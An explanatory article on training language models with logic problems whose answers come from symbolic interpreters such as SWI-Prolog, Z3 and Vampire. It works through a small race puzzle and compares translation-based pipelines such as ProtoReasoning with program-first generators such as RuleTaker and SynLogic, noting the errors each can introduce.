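# Training language models on logic problems whose answers come from a symbolic interpreter

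## What is an interpreter-derived answer?

An interpreter-derived answer is an answer to a logic problem that comes from running a program. A person or a model first rewrites the problem in a formal language. An interpreter, software that executes programs by fixed rules, then runs the rewritten version, and its output goes into a dataset as the correct answer. Companies and university groups use such datasets to train language models to reason more reliably.

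This problem is typical, though smaller than most: "Ann, Bo and Cy ran a race with no ties. Ann finished before Bo. Cy finished immediately after Ann. Who was second?" Most readers can solve it in a few seconds, but a training set needs thousands of these problems, many far harder, each with an answer that the developers can trust.

### Answers from people and from models

People can be paid to write the answers. For an article published by the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training tasks, and heard prices of roughly $200 to $2,000 per task. Most of those tasks involve software or office work and probably cost more to build than a logic puzzle. The interviewees' main complaint, which also applies to logic puzzles, was that finding experts is fairly easy but checking the quality of their work gets harder as the number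 of experts grows. One interviewee asked how a buyer could know that the contractors weren't using a language model.

For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write about 1,430 examples, each a conclusion to judge true, false or unknown from a short set of premises. The work took 980 hours, or about 41 minutes per example, including the matching logical formulas and several rounds of checking. At that pace, one person working full time would need about fifteen years to write the 43,021 Prolog problems that He, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected with an automated pipeline for *ProtoReasoning*.

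That care did not keep errors out of FOLIO. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 of its examples by hand and reported that 8.4% had wrong answers. They also reported correcting 17 answers, which is closer to 6% of 275, so the exact rate is unclear. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 step-by-step derivations that people had written for FOLIO problems, and only 202 passed every check. Most of the failing steps did follow from the full set of premises, so the usual fault was citing too few of them, but 21 steps were errors of reasoning.

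Language models answer faster and more cheaply, but they make more mistakes as the problems get longer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on whether a given statement was provable from a logic program. The models were nearly perfect on short chains of rules. On chains 20 rules deep, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 67% right, where random guessing would get 50%. That figure will soon be out of date, because newer models have come out since and the test capped how much a model could write. The interpreter SWI-Prolog took about half a second on even the largest program.

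Answers from models also seem to be less useful for training. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) compared training with checking code to training with model-written solutions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, training with checking code improved on the starting model by 14%, and training with model-written solutions improved on it by 4%.

### Chains of thought and two ways of training

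A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For the race puzzle, a model might write that Cy comes in right behind Ann and Bo is somewhere behind Ann. Bo must then be behind Cy too, so Cy is second.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model to imitate example answers to questions, often with a chain of thought between the question and the answer. A language model can write this reasoning instead of a person. For *ProtoReasoning*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, and an interpreter produced the answers to the logic problems.

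Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without giving it solutions to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), large-scale training of this kind encourages models to write longer chains of thought.

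The marking program takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same mark. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts it with a learned reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to score answers, which has weaknesses that the model in training can find and exploit. One drawback, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, is that correct attempts may be rare, and the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it gets a 0.

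For a puzzle like the race, the marking program usually compares the model's answer with a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the program gives every correct attempt a score of 0. So the quality of the training depends heavily on where the stored answer came from.

### Prolog: facts, rules and queries

Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, is a common choice for writing puzzles formally. A Prolog programmer states what is true and then asks a question, mostly without spelling out the steps of the computation. A fact is an unconditional statement, a rule is a statement that holds if certain others hold, and a query is the question. In a minimal example from *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025), *a* is a fact, one rule makes *b* true if *a* is true, another makes *c* true if *b* is true, and the query is whether *c* is true. Prolog concludes that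 it is.

Programs get more useful once they contain variables. The program below has the same structure as an example that Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003) work through in *Proof Search*, with two runners in place of their letters:

```
trained(dee).
trained(eli).
rested(dee).
rested(eli).
entered(eli).

may_start(X) :- trained(X), rested(X), entered(X).

?- may_start(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter marks a variable, which can stand for anyone. So the rule means that X may start if X has trained, rested and entered. The last line is a query to find who may start.

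To answer the query, Prolog searches the program from top to bottom for a fact or the left-hand side of a rule that matches it. Only the rule for `may_start` matches, so Prolog replaces the query with the rule's three conditions and checks them from left to right. The first match for `trained(X)` is `trained(dee)`, so Prolog replaces X with `dee` everywhere. The condition `rested(dee)` is a fact, but `entered(dee)` matches nothing, so this attempt fails.

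Prolog then backtracks, which means it returns to the most recent point where it had another option. It has no other way to satisfy `rested(dee)`, but `trained(X)` also matches `trained(eli)`. Setting X to `eli` satisfies all three conditions, so Prolog reports `X = eli`. If the user asks for another answer, Prolog backtracks again, finds no options left and returns `false`.

A `false` answer needs careful interpretation because Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove from the program as false. This convention, known as the closed-world assumption, works well for some kinds of information, provided the list of facts is complete. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives an example in which the user lists only the electrical switches that are up, and the system concludes that all the others are down.

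However, puzzles often leave things open. Suppose a program about the race contained only the fact `before(ann, bo)`. The queries `before(cy, bo)` and `before(bo, cy)` would both fail, although in a race with no ties one of them has to be true. *"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"*, a page of the Quintus Prolog manual, warns against treating a failed query as false. If a database offers no proof that Adam is dead, we can't conclude that he is alive unless we also assume that the database is complete. FOLIO avoids the problem by having "unknown" as a third answer. In one of its examples, every premise about a particular bird concerns a turkey named Tom, and the conclusion "Joey is a wild turkey" is labeled "unknown", where a simple Prolog version would return `false`.

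### Running the race puzzle

The full race puzzle has exactly one solution and fits in a few lines of Prolog. Three of the commands come from SWI-Prolog's *lists.pl*, a standard library for handling lists. `permutation` produces every ordering of a list, one at a time. `nextto(X, Y, List)` holds when Y directly follows X in the list. `nth1(I, List, X)` gives the position I of X, counting from one.

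```
finish(Order) :-
    permutation([ann, bo, cy], Order),
    before(ann, bo, Order),
    nextto(ann, cy, Order).

before(X, Y, Order) :-
    nth1(I, Order, X),
    nth1(J, Order, Y),
    I < J.

second(Who) :- finish([_, Who, _]).

?- second(Who).
```

The rule for `finish` describes an acceptable result of the race: some ordering of the three runners in which Ann is ahead of Bo and Cy comes directly after Ann. The rule for `second` picks out the middle runner, with underscores for the two places that don't matter. Three runners can finish in six orders:

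| Finishing order | Ann before Bo? | Cy directly after Ann? | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bo, Cy | yes | no | no |
| Ann, Cy, Bo | yes | yes | yes |
| Bo, Ann, Cy | no | yes | no |
| Bo, Cy, Ann | no | no | no |
| Cy, Ann, Bo | yes | no | no |
| Cy, Bo, Ann | no | no | no |

Prolog tries the orders in this list one at a time. The order Ann, Bo, Cy passes the test on Ann and Bo but fails the other test because Bo stands between Ann and Cy. Prolog then backtracks to `permutation`, which supplies Ann, Cy, Bo. This order passes both tests, and the interpreter prints `Who = cy`. If the user asks for more answers, Prolog tries the remaining four orders, rejects them all and stops.

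Running the search to the end shows that there is only one answer. Each clue alone would leave the question open. "Ann finished before Bo" allows three orders, with a different runner second in each, and "Cy finished immediately after Ann" allows two, with Cy second in one and Ann in the other. Puzzle writers sometimes miss a second solution. *SymStep* (2026) used a program to check its grid puzzles for unique solutions, and found that two of the puzzles originally chosen for its set of fourteen had two valid answers each.

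Trying every order is only practical for small puzzles. Ten runners can finish in 3,628,800 orders, and generating them all takes a prohibitive amount of computation, according to the SWI-Prolog documentation.

### Solvers and theorem provers

Some pipelines use a constraint solver such as Z3 instead of Prolog. The user gives the solver a set of conditions, and the solver looks for values that meet all of them. For the race, the conditions would be that each runner has a whole number from 1 to 3, that the numbers all differ, that Ann's is smaller than Bo's and that Cy's is Ann's plus one. The solution is Ann 1, Cy 2, Bo 3. To prove that Cy must be second, the user adds the condition that Cy's number is not 2, and the solver reports that no solution exists. Ansari and Liza test entailment in general the same way, because a conclusion follows from some premises if the premises and the negation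 of the conclusion cannot all be true together. A theorem prover such as Vampire takes formulas of first-order logic (logic with "for all" and "there exists") and searches for a proof, typically by deriving a contradiction from the premises and the negated conclusion. Neither tool makes the closed-world assumption, so a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute can come out as unknown. Both tools can prove any conclusion from contradictory premises, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Ansari and Liza therefore check separately that the premises can all be true together.

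### What the run guarantees

The run of the race program establishes that Cy is second in every finishing order that meets the program's conditions. As long as the interpreter itself works correctly, that result is as secure as a sum done on a calculator, and anyone who repeats the run will get it again. (Some programs never return an answer at all. A rule like `p :- p`, which makes *p* depend on itself, sends Prolog round in circles forever.)

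The guarantee covers only the program. Ansari and Liza point out more generally that a solver can show that one formula follows from others, but not that the formulas match the sentences they came from. Prolog treats `ann` as a bare name and is not given the English text of the puzzle. The step from "Cy is second in the program" to "Cy was second in the race" holds only if the program is faithful, that is, if it means the same thing as the puzzle.

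A reader can check by eye that the race program matches the problem. The call to `permutation` encodes "Ann, Bo and Cy ran a race with no ties", along with the unstated assumption that nobody else ran. `before(ann, bo, Order)` encodes "Ann finished before Bo", and `nextto(ann, cy, Order)` encodes "Cy finished immediately after Ann", with the names in the order SWI-Prolog's definition requires. The interpreter does not check this match, so a program that left out the condition "immediately" would also run without error.

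## How does a model turn a written puzzle into a program that yields an answer?

Language models translated puzzles into programs to answer questions before anyone collected the results as training data. In 2023, three research groups built systems in which the model wrote the program and a solver did the reasoning.

### Translating a question to answer it

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) prompted a model with the grammar of a formal language, a few sample translations and a new problem to translate. Each kind of problem had its own formal language and its own tool. FOLIO problems, for example, went to a theorem prover, and logic questions from the US law school admission test went to Z3. If the tool returned an error message, the model used it to revise its translation.

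With GPT-4 as the translator, 79.9% of the FOLIO translations ran without error, but only 32.6% of the law school translations did. A set of ordering puzzles much like the race was easier, and every translation ran. About one in eight of those programs still gave the wrong answer, and error messages could not help because there were none. On FOLIO, revisions based on error messages raised the share of translations that ran to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Pan and colleagues explained that error messages help a model turn invalid formulas into valid ones, but a valid formula can still misstate the problem.

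Newer models write formal code with much less trouble. In *Case study* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 easily wrote programs and tests for the first third of P-99, a well-known set of Prolog exercises. It could also, for the most part, prove that the programs stop and return the right type of result. It had more difficulty proving that they compute what the exercises require, and the researchers worked with it on those proofs and checked each output.

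*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sent all its problems to Z3. On word problems that require systems of equations, it got 69.4% right, against 46.5% for the same model using chain-of-thought reasoning. Z3 could also detect when conditions contradicted each other or allowed more than one answer, which an ordinary program interpreter misses, and the system could then decline to answer.

In the race puzzle, the solver can catch some translation errors but not others. If a model translates "immediately after" as "after", two finishing orders fit, Ann, Bo, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bo, so the solver can flag the question as ambiguous. If the model instead swaps the names in the second clue, so that Ann comes immediately after Cy, only the order Cy, Ann, Bo fits, and the solver wrongly reports that Ann was second, without any warning.

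Another precaution is to translate the same problem several times. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected ten translations into first-order logic, ran them through a theorem prover and took the most common answer. Voting compensates for occasional mistakes, such as the syntax errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations, but it helps less when the model makes the same mistake every time. In one example, the premises were that people who read books gain knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*, but the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge because the translation never stated that Harry is a person.

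Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024), in *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, had the model reason in comments inside its Prolog code to fill in information the puzzle left unstated. For a puzzle about a four-digit number, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that the first digit cannot be 0, then added that condition to the program. If a program failed to run, the model wrote another. The answer came from the first program that ran, without a vote among several programs, so it was accepted even if that program misstated the problem.

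### Keeping the results as training data

The same translations could also be used for training. In *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate the training questions of two logic datasets, then ran the translations with Pyke, a solver that applies rules to known facts until it answers the query. Pyke normally returns only the answer, so the researchers edited its source code to print every rule it applied, every name it substituted for a variable and every new fact it derived. These printouts became training text, with 41,433 examples from one of the datasets. The trained model wrote out such steps itself and needed no solver.

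Yang, Chen and Tam (2024), in *Arithmetic Reasoning with LLM*, wanted models to write Prolog rather than imitate a solver. They had GPT-4 write a program for each of the 8,792 problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with answers. They used the answers to find faulty programs, which they corrected by hand until every output was right. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a dataset of 5,125 formalisations, also for teaching models to translate, but with a weaker filter, since the researchers kept any formalisation that ran.

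In mathematics, researchers have used translation to produce new problems from old ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (2024) describes rewriting problems in SMT-LIB, a notation that Z3 and similar solvers share, so that a program can alter them. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model translates a problem and makes a new formal problem from it. A solver computes the new answer, and the model writes the new problem in English.

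### ProtoReasoning: from web puzzle to Prolog program

In June 2025, He and colleagues at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *ProtoReasoning*, mentioned above for its 43,021 Prolog problems. They collected reasoning problems from the web, some with answers and some just logical stories, and used SWI-Prolog to work out every answer. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they therefore did not need problems with known answers.

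Suppose that the race puzzle was among the problems they collected. The next step is to give it to a language model with a long prompt, which describes the model as an expert in logic and Prolog and sets out rules for the program. A translation that follows these rules could keep the earlier definitions of `finish` and `before` and add the following:

```
:- use_module(library(http/json)).

solve_json :-
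    (   finish(Order)
    ->  Answer = json([order = Order])
    ;   Answer = json([result = 'No valid solution found'])
    ),
    json_write(current_output, Answer, [width(0)]).
```

The first line loads a library for writing JSON, a common text format for structured data. The part in parentheses sets the answer to the order `finish` found, or to a fixed message if `finish` fails. The last line prints the answer, which for the race is `{"order": ["ann", "cy", "bo"]}`.

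He and colleagues do not give a reason for each rule, but most of the reasons are easy to infer. The first rule forbids the model to write any conclusion into the code. Without it, a model that had guessed the result could write the single fact `finish([ann, cy, bo]).`, and SWI-Prolog would return that order just as it does after a real search, so the stored answer would be the model's guess. For the same reason, the program must carry out any calculation the puzzle involves. A program about race times, for example, must subtract one time from another instead of stating the gap.

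The second rule allows only one query, `solve_json`. In the previous section, finding the runner in second place took the query `second(Who)`, and other puzzles would need other queries. With one fixed name, the model has to write only the program, and the same command can run every program in the collection:

```
swipl -q -f prolog_program.pl -t solve_json,halt
```

This starts SWI-Prolog without its welcome message, loads the program, runs `solve_json` and quits.

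The answer must be in JSON because a program will later compare it with a model's answer. Prolog's normal output, such as `Who = cy`, depends on the programmer's choice of variable names. SWI-Prolog also prints variables without a value under internal names such as `_123`, which can change from run to run. He and colleagues therefore ban internal variables and intermediate results from the output, and require JSON that Python can read.

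Programs are also not allowed to use random logic, because the pipeline stores one answer per program. If a program shuffled the runners before choosing one, a second run could give a different answer from the stored one.

If a puzzle has no solution, the program must print the fixed message in the code above. Otherwise programs might report the failure differently or print nothing, making the comparison unreliable. However, a faulty translation of a solvable puzzle can also produce this message. Ye and colleagues treated contradictory conditions as a sign of a bad translation, but in ProtoReasoning "No valid solution found" is an answer like any other. The prompt also has no rule for puzzles with several solutions. The program above would print the first order that fits and stop.

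Finally, the model must make easily guessed questions harder to guess, especially true/false and multiple-choice ones. "Who was second?" has three possible answers, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The program above therefore solves for the whole finishing order, which has six possibilities. A correct yes-or-no answer can also be weak evidence of sound reasoning. On the longest programs tested by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements unprovable but identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

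This last rule is hard to reconcile with the opening of the same prompt, where He and colleagues ask for "complete logical consistency" between the program and the original description. Querying for the full order changes the puzzle's question, even if the program states every clue correctly. A second prompt then has the model write a harder variant in Prolog, perhaps with more runners or an extra clue, which moves the program further from the original puzzle. SWI-Prolog runs this variant, and its output becomes the stored answer.

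### Training on the program

The model in training receives the Prolog program and the query, not the race puzzle, with instructions to act as a "Prolog code execution expert" and simulate SWI-Prolog version 8.2.4 on a Linux computer. Its task is to predict exactly what the interpreter would print. For the race, it would have to search the finishing orders in its chain of thought and then write the JSON answer.

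He and colleagues chose this task because they suspect that different-looking problems often share a pattern of reasoning, which they call a prototype. For example, a seating puzzle and a race puzzle may both require ordering a list under constraints. A Prolog program drops much of a puzzle's wording but keeps its constraints, so training on programs might also help a model solve puzzles in English.

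*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* has the opposite aim. There the model reads a maths problem in English and writes Prolog, and the interpreter does the computing. The datasets differ in the same way:

| Work | What the model reads in training | What it learns to write | How the researchers filtered the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A problem in English | The formal version and the solver's steps | Kept translations that ran |
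| Yang and colleagues | A problem in English | A Prolog program | Corrected programs until the outputs matched known answers |
| *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* | A problem in English | A formal version | Kept translations that ran |
| He and colleagues | A Prolog program | The program's output | Kept programs that a model solved on some attempts but not all |

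### Did anyone compare the programs with the puzzles?

He and colleagues report no check that the programs match the puzzles. They ask the translating model for consistency but do not describe testing for it. Their "verification system" compares a model's answer with the interpreter's output. The later filtering sorts programs by how often a model solves them, which tests only whether the model can predict that output, so a badly translated program can pass both steps.

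For one experiment, the researchers prepared 453 puzzles from Enigmata-Eval in both Prolog and English. This benchmark comes with its own program for marking answers. Using that program to mark the interpreter's answers would have shown how often the translations preserved the puzzle, but the paper gives no such figure.

The missing check matters less here than it would elsewhere because the training example consists of a program and its output, and the output is correct for that program even if the program misrepresents the puzzle. He and colleagues are right in this sense when they write that an interpreter lets them make problems harder without introducing wrong answers.

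It would not hold if someone attached the derived answers to the original puzzles. If the translation of the race left out "immediately", the program above would print Ann, Bo, Cy, the first order that fits. That answer is wrong for the English puzzle, and training with verifiable rewards would give 0 to every model that correctly put Cy second.

### Why run the program instead of reading it?

A short program can look so simple that running it seems unnecessary. An example in the appendix of *ProtoReasoning* shows the risk. He and colleagues describe a family in which Bob and Lisa are the children of John and Mary. Ann and James are Bob's children, and Carol is Lisa's only child. The part of the program about siblings amounts to this:

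```
parent(mary, bob).
parent(mary, lisa).
parent(john, bob).
parent(john, lisa).
parent(lisa, carol).
parent(bob, ann).
parent(bob, james).

sibling(X, Y) :- parent(Z, X), parent(Z, Y), X \= Y.

?- sibling(X, Y).
```

The rule makes X and Y siblings if they share a parent Z and are different. The SWI-Prolog documentation defines `\=` as the negation of `=`, so it succeeds only if Prolog cannot make the two sides equal. Without this condition, everyone with a listed parent would be their own sibling.

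The paper lists four answers to the query: Bob and Lisa, Ann and James, and each pair again in reverse. Most readers would probably give the same four, but Prolog returns six, because it goes through the parents one at a time:

| Z | Answers that Prolog finds |
|---|---|
| Mary | Bob and Lisa; Lisa and Bob |
| John | Bob and Lisa; Lisa and Bob |
| Lisa | None, because Carol is an only child |
| Bob | Ann and James; James and Ann |

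Prolog returns an answer for every proof it finds, and Bob and Lisa can be proved siblings through either parent, so it repeats that answer. Another query in the appendix asks which of Mary's children have children of their own. The paper lists Bob and Lisa, but Prolog returns Bob twice, once for each of his children, and then Lisa. The appendix answers look like what a person would expect rather than copied interpreter output. They only illustrate how Prolog works, and the answers in the dataset come from actual runs. If someone had written the dataset's answers in the same way, a model that simulated SWI-Prolog perfectly would get these two wrong.

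The order of the conditions matters too. If `X \= Y` came first in the sibling rule, Prolog would test it before X and Y had values. Two variables without values can always be made equal, so the test would fail and the query would return no siblings. Yang and colleagues train models on reordered copies of their programs on the grounds that order does not affect the result, which is often true of simple facts and arithmetic but not of a condition like this one.

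Language models also misread programs, especially long ones. Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept their test programs simple, with only one rule for each relation, so that answering never required backtracking. At the greatest depth, GPT-5.5 typically began the proof correctly and then reported that a necessary fact was missing, although the program contained it.

A program can run without error and still give the wrong answer to a question about the family. Suppose a puzzle asks how many pairs of siblings there are, and the correct answer is two (Bob and Lisa, and Ann and James). A natural way to count them in Prolog is to collect the results with `findall`, but this gives six because `findall` lists an instance for every proof, according to SICStus Prolog's *8.12 All Solutions*. Using `setof`, which removes duplicates in SWI-Prolog, reduces the count to four, because "Bob and Lisa" and "Lisa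 and Bob" are still separate results. To get two, the program must also count each pair only once, for example by requiring the first name to come before the second in the alphabet.

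## What changes if the program is made first and the wording second?

The pipelines in the previous section start from a written puzzle, and a model has to work out what it means. In a program-first pipeline, a generator (an ordinary program that makes random choices) builds a formal problem, an interpreter solves it, and the wording comes last.

To make a race puzzle this way, a generator could pick four names and draw conditions at random from the two kinds in the original puzzle. Each kind has a template, a sentence with gaps for the names:

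| Condition in the program | Template | Sentence in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| `before(fay, dee, Order)` | X finished before Y. | Fay finished before Dee. |
| `nextto(dee, gus, Order)` | Y finished immediately after X. | Gus finished immediately after Dee. |
| `before(eli, fay, Order)` | X finished before Y. | Eli finished before Fay. |

The interpreter searches the 24 possible orders. Three of them fit the first two conditions, because Eli can finish first, second or last. The generator can test whether more than one order fits and add conditions until only one is left, here Eli, Fay, Dee, Gus. It then prints the sentences with a question such as "Who was third?" and stores "Dee" as the answer.

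Nobody has to interpret a puzzle when the program is made first, but the text can still fail to match the program. If a programmer mistakenly wrote the second template as "X finished immediately after Y", that clue would be reversed in every puzzle that used it. The interpreter would still solve each program correctly, but many of the stored answers would be wrong for the English text.

### From RuleTaker to grammars

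Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) presented RuleTaker, an early large collection of this kind, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their generator wrote a random set of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, and a program applied the rules until nothing new followed. The statements it derived and their negations became true-or-false questions, as did statements it could not derive, which count as false under the closed-world assumption. Three templates turned the rules into English. RuleTaker has five datasets of 100,000 questions each.

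In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true. "Dave is blue" counts as false only because nothing in the text implies it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added a version with "unknown" as a third answer, and supplied every possible proof for each question that had one, which for some questions meant more than 3,000 proofs.

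The new version had errors of its own. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) compared the new version's labels with those from the paper's own solver-based implementation, found that around 1% disagreed, and traced the errors to the conversion from the closed-world data. No one had translated a puzzle at any point, so program-first data can contain wrong answers even when the wording is fine.

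Random facts and rules also gave Clark and colleagues little control over what a proof looked like. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, built the proof first. Their generator, FLD, uses a small set of basic inference rules that together can produce every valid inference in first-order logic. It joins randomly chosen rules into a tree with the conclusion at the root and the premises at the leaves. The leaves, mixed with irrelevant facts, become the text of the problem, and the root becomes the statement to prove. The generator negates the root to make a statement that the facts disprove, and deletes some of the leaves to make an "unknown" one. The construction determines the answer, so no solver is needed to find it.

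Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, objected that such proof generators take a lot of specialised code and that their proofs can seem longer than they really are, since one step may join two statements and the next may split them apart again. Sileo instead uses a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, in which every rule produces both simple English and TPTP, a standard input language for theorem provers. Each sentence is therefore generated together with its formula.

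The generator draws between 1 and 32 premises and one hypothesis, and the prover Vampire labels the pair using the contradiction test described earlier. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premises, "contradiction" if it conflicts with them, and "neutral" otherwise. This method is simple but gives less control over the output. Neutral pairs outnumbered the others by an order of magnitude, so Sileo had to discard most of them, starting with those that a simple classifier could identify by counting logical words.

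### Generators in current use

*PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began with written puzzles from school competitions, books, blogs and existing benchmarks. A language model picked out candidates, and people reviewed them and kept 86. The researchers then encoded each puzzle by hand in a small language of their own, and from then on, the program comes before the wording.

In one seed puzzle, students buy food. Its specification lists what may vary, including the number of students, the number of foods and all the names. It also creates a true-or-false variable for each pair of student and food, which records whether that student bought that food. Some conditions appear in every variant, such as that the students bought at least one kind of food, and the generator draws the rest at random. Each random condition has two templates, a Z3 formula and a sentence, and the generator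 fills both with the same names. The race generator above works the same way but uses Prolog instead of Z3.

Xiong and colleagues generated 1,000 variants of each of the 86 seeds. Z3 solved the variants of 72 seeds, and formulas or ordinary code solved those of the other 14. They then removed duplicates, including puzzles that differed only in names or order, which left 83,657 of the 86,000 puzzles. One seed, about an exam, had 678 repeats among its 1,000 variants because it had so little to vary. Hard variants were scarce because the more conditions a generator draws at random, the more likely they are to conflict and leave the puzzle with no solution.

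Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built *SynLogic* from 35 types of task, such as Sudoku and ciphers, without using seed puzzles. They took existing data for two types and wrote their own generators for the other 33, because almost none of the benchmarks with such tasks had published theirs. Each type needed code that follows the puzzle's rules, settings that control difficulty (such as the size of a Sudoku grid), a text template and a verifier.

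The verifier is useful for tasks with many correct answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and there may be several ways to do it. Comparing a model's answer with a single stored solution would mark the other solutions wrong, but a verifier can calculate the result of whatever the model wrote. Liu and colleagues produced about 33,000 harder problems to train a model with 32 billion parameters, and 16,000 easier ones for a model with 7 billion.

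Other collections have more task types. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) has more than 100 generators. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) argue in *Reasoning Core* that the number of tasks matters less than the breadth of each one. Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and the Towers of Hanoi are planning problems with fixed rules, whereas the *Reasoning Core* planning generator makes up new rules each time. Lacombe and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model trained on one planning domain, stacking blocks, does not cope with minor variations on it.

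Their suite, published in March 2026, has 28 task families, including first-order logic, planning, grammars, cause and effect, and equations. Outside tools check the problems, with Vampire or a similar prover for logic, a planner for plans and an algebra library for equations. The logic problems come from a grammar like Sileo's. Producing 10 million examples took about three days on 48 processor threads, or nearly 40 per second. At that rate, the suite would produce as many problems as ProtoReasoning's whole Prolog set in under twenty minutes. This comparison somewhat favors the suite, because 80% of the 10 million examples are at the lowest difficulty setting.

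### When a model writes the words

All of these generators use templates or grammars to produce their English. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,100 puzzles for testing models, uses a language model instead. Its generator samples a formula made of clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. GPT-4o makes up a story, gives each variable a meaning in it, such as "Bob performs in jazz", and then words the clauses one at a time. The question is whether all the conditions can hold together, and a solver supplies the answer.

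One of the paper's formulas, with its variables replaced by their meanings in a story about three musicians, has these four clauses:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Carol-rock | Carol performs in rock. |
| not Bob-jazz, or Alice-jazz | Either Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does. |
| not Alice-jazz | Alice does not perform in jazz. |
| not Carol-rock, or Bob-jazz | Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz. |

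Carol performs in rock, so by the last clause Bob performs in jazz. By the second clause Alice must then perform in jazz too, but the third clause rules that out, so no arrangement works.

Wei and colleagues checked 100 puzzles by hand. The stories matched the formulas every time, and the clauses were worded correctly 97% of the time. In the error they describe, the clause meant that if Dr. Brown has project 0, he also has project 1. GPT-4o wrote that if Dr. Brown does *not* have project 0, he has project 1.

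The same misplaced "not" in the second clause above would produce "If Bob does not perform in jazz, Alice does." Carol could then perform in rock and Bob in jazz, with Alice in neither, and all four sentences would be true. The correct answer would change from no to yes, but the stored answer would still be no.

It is not entirely clear whether the 97% refers to puzzles or to clauses. The difference is large because the puzzles have 20.6 clauses on average. If 3% of clauses were wrong, independently of one another, only a little over half of the puzzles would be free of errors, rather than 97%. The sample consisted of whole puzzles, which suggests that the figure refers to puzzles. Either way, it describes puzzles that had already passed two automatic checks.

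*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) used both templates and a language model to put formulas into words. The templates recast a formula as a problem about, for example, locked doors, room lighting or people passing letters. The model received two statements, such as "the butler is innocent" and "the detective is the murderer", and wrote a paragraph conveying that at least one was true. Of the clauses the model worded, 95.4% passed validation at the first attempt, and 3.3% needed a fallback.

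In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), a language model writes a background story, the theorem prover Prover9 builds the reasoning and determines which statements are true, and the language model then puts the formulas into words.

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *LogicPro*, took their programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, instead of generating them. They collected 2,360 exercises with standard Python solutions and had GPT-4 write up to 300 test inputs for each. A model then combined an exercise with an input to make a word problem. For example, one exercise asks in how many ways a person can climb a staircase by taking one or two steps at a time, and with the input 17 it becomes a story about a staircase with 17 steps.

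A model also adapts the standard solution to that input and makes it print its intermediate results along with the answer. For the staircase these are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two, up to 2,584. Another model writes out the reasoning from the printout. After several filters removed faulty items, 540,000 problems remained. The original solutions are presumably reliable, but a model both writes the word problem and modifies the code, so the two can describe different problems.

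### Templates against model-written wording

Once a programmer has checked a template, they don't need to check each sentence it produces. But the sentences sound alike, so a model may learn the phrasing instead of the logic. Clark and colleagues tested this by paying people to rewrite RuleTaker's facts and rules in their own words. A model that was 99% accurate on template sentences got 66.6% on the rewritten ones. Adding rewritten examples to the training data raised the score to 98.8%.

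The rewriting may have caused some of that drop. One person turned "Alan is blue" into "He often feels rather blue", which changes a color into a mood. This sentence would pass the automatic check, which tested whether the rewritten text mentioned all the right attributes. The experiment also used RoBERTa, a small model by current standards.

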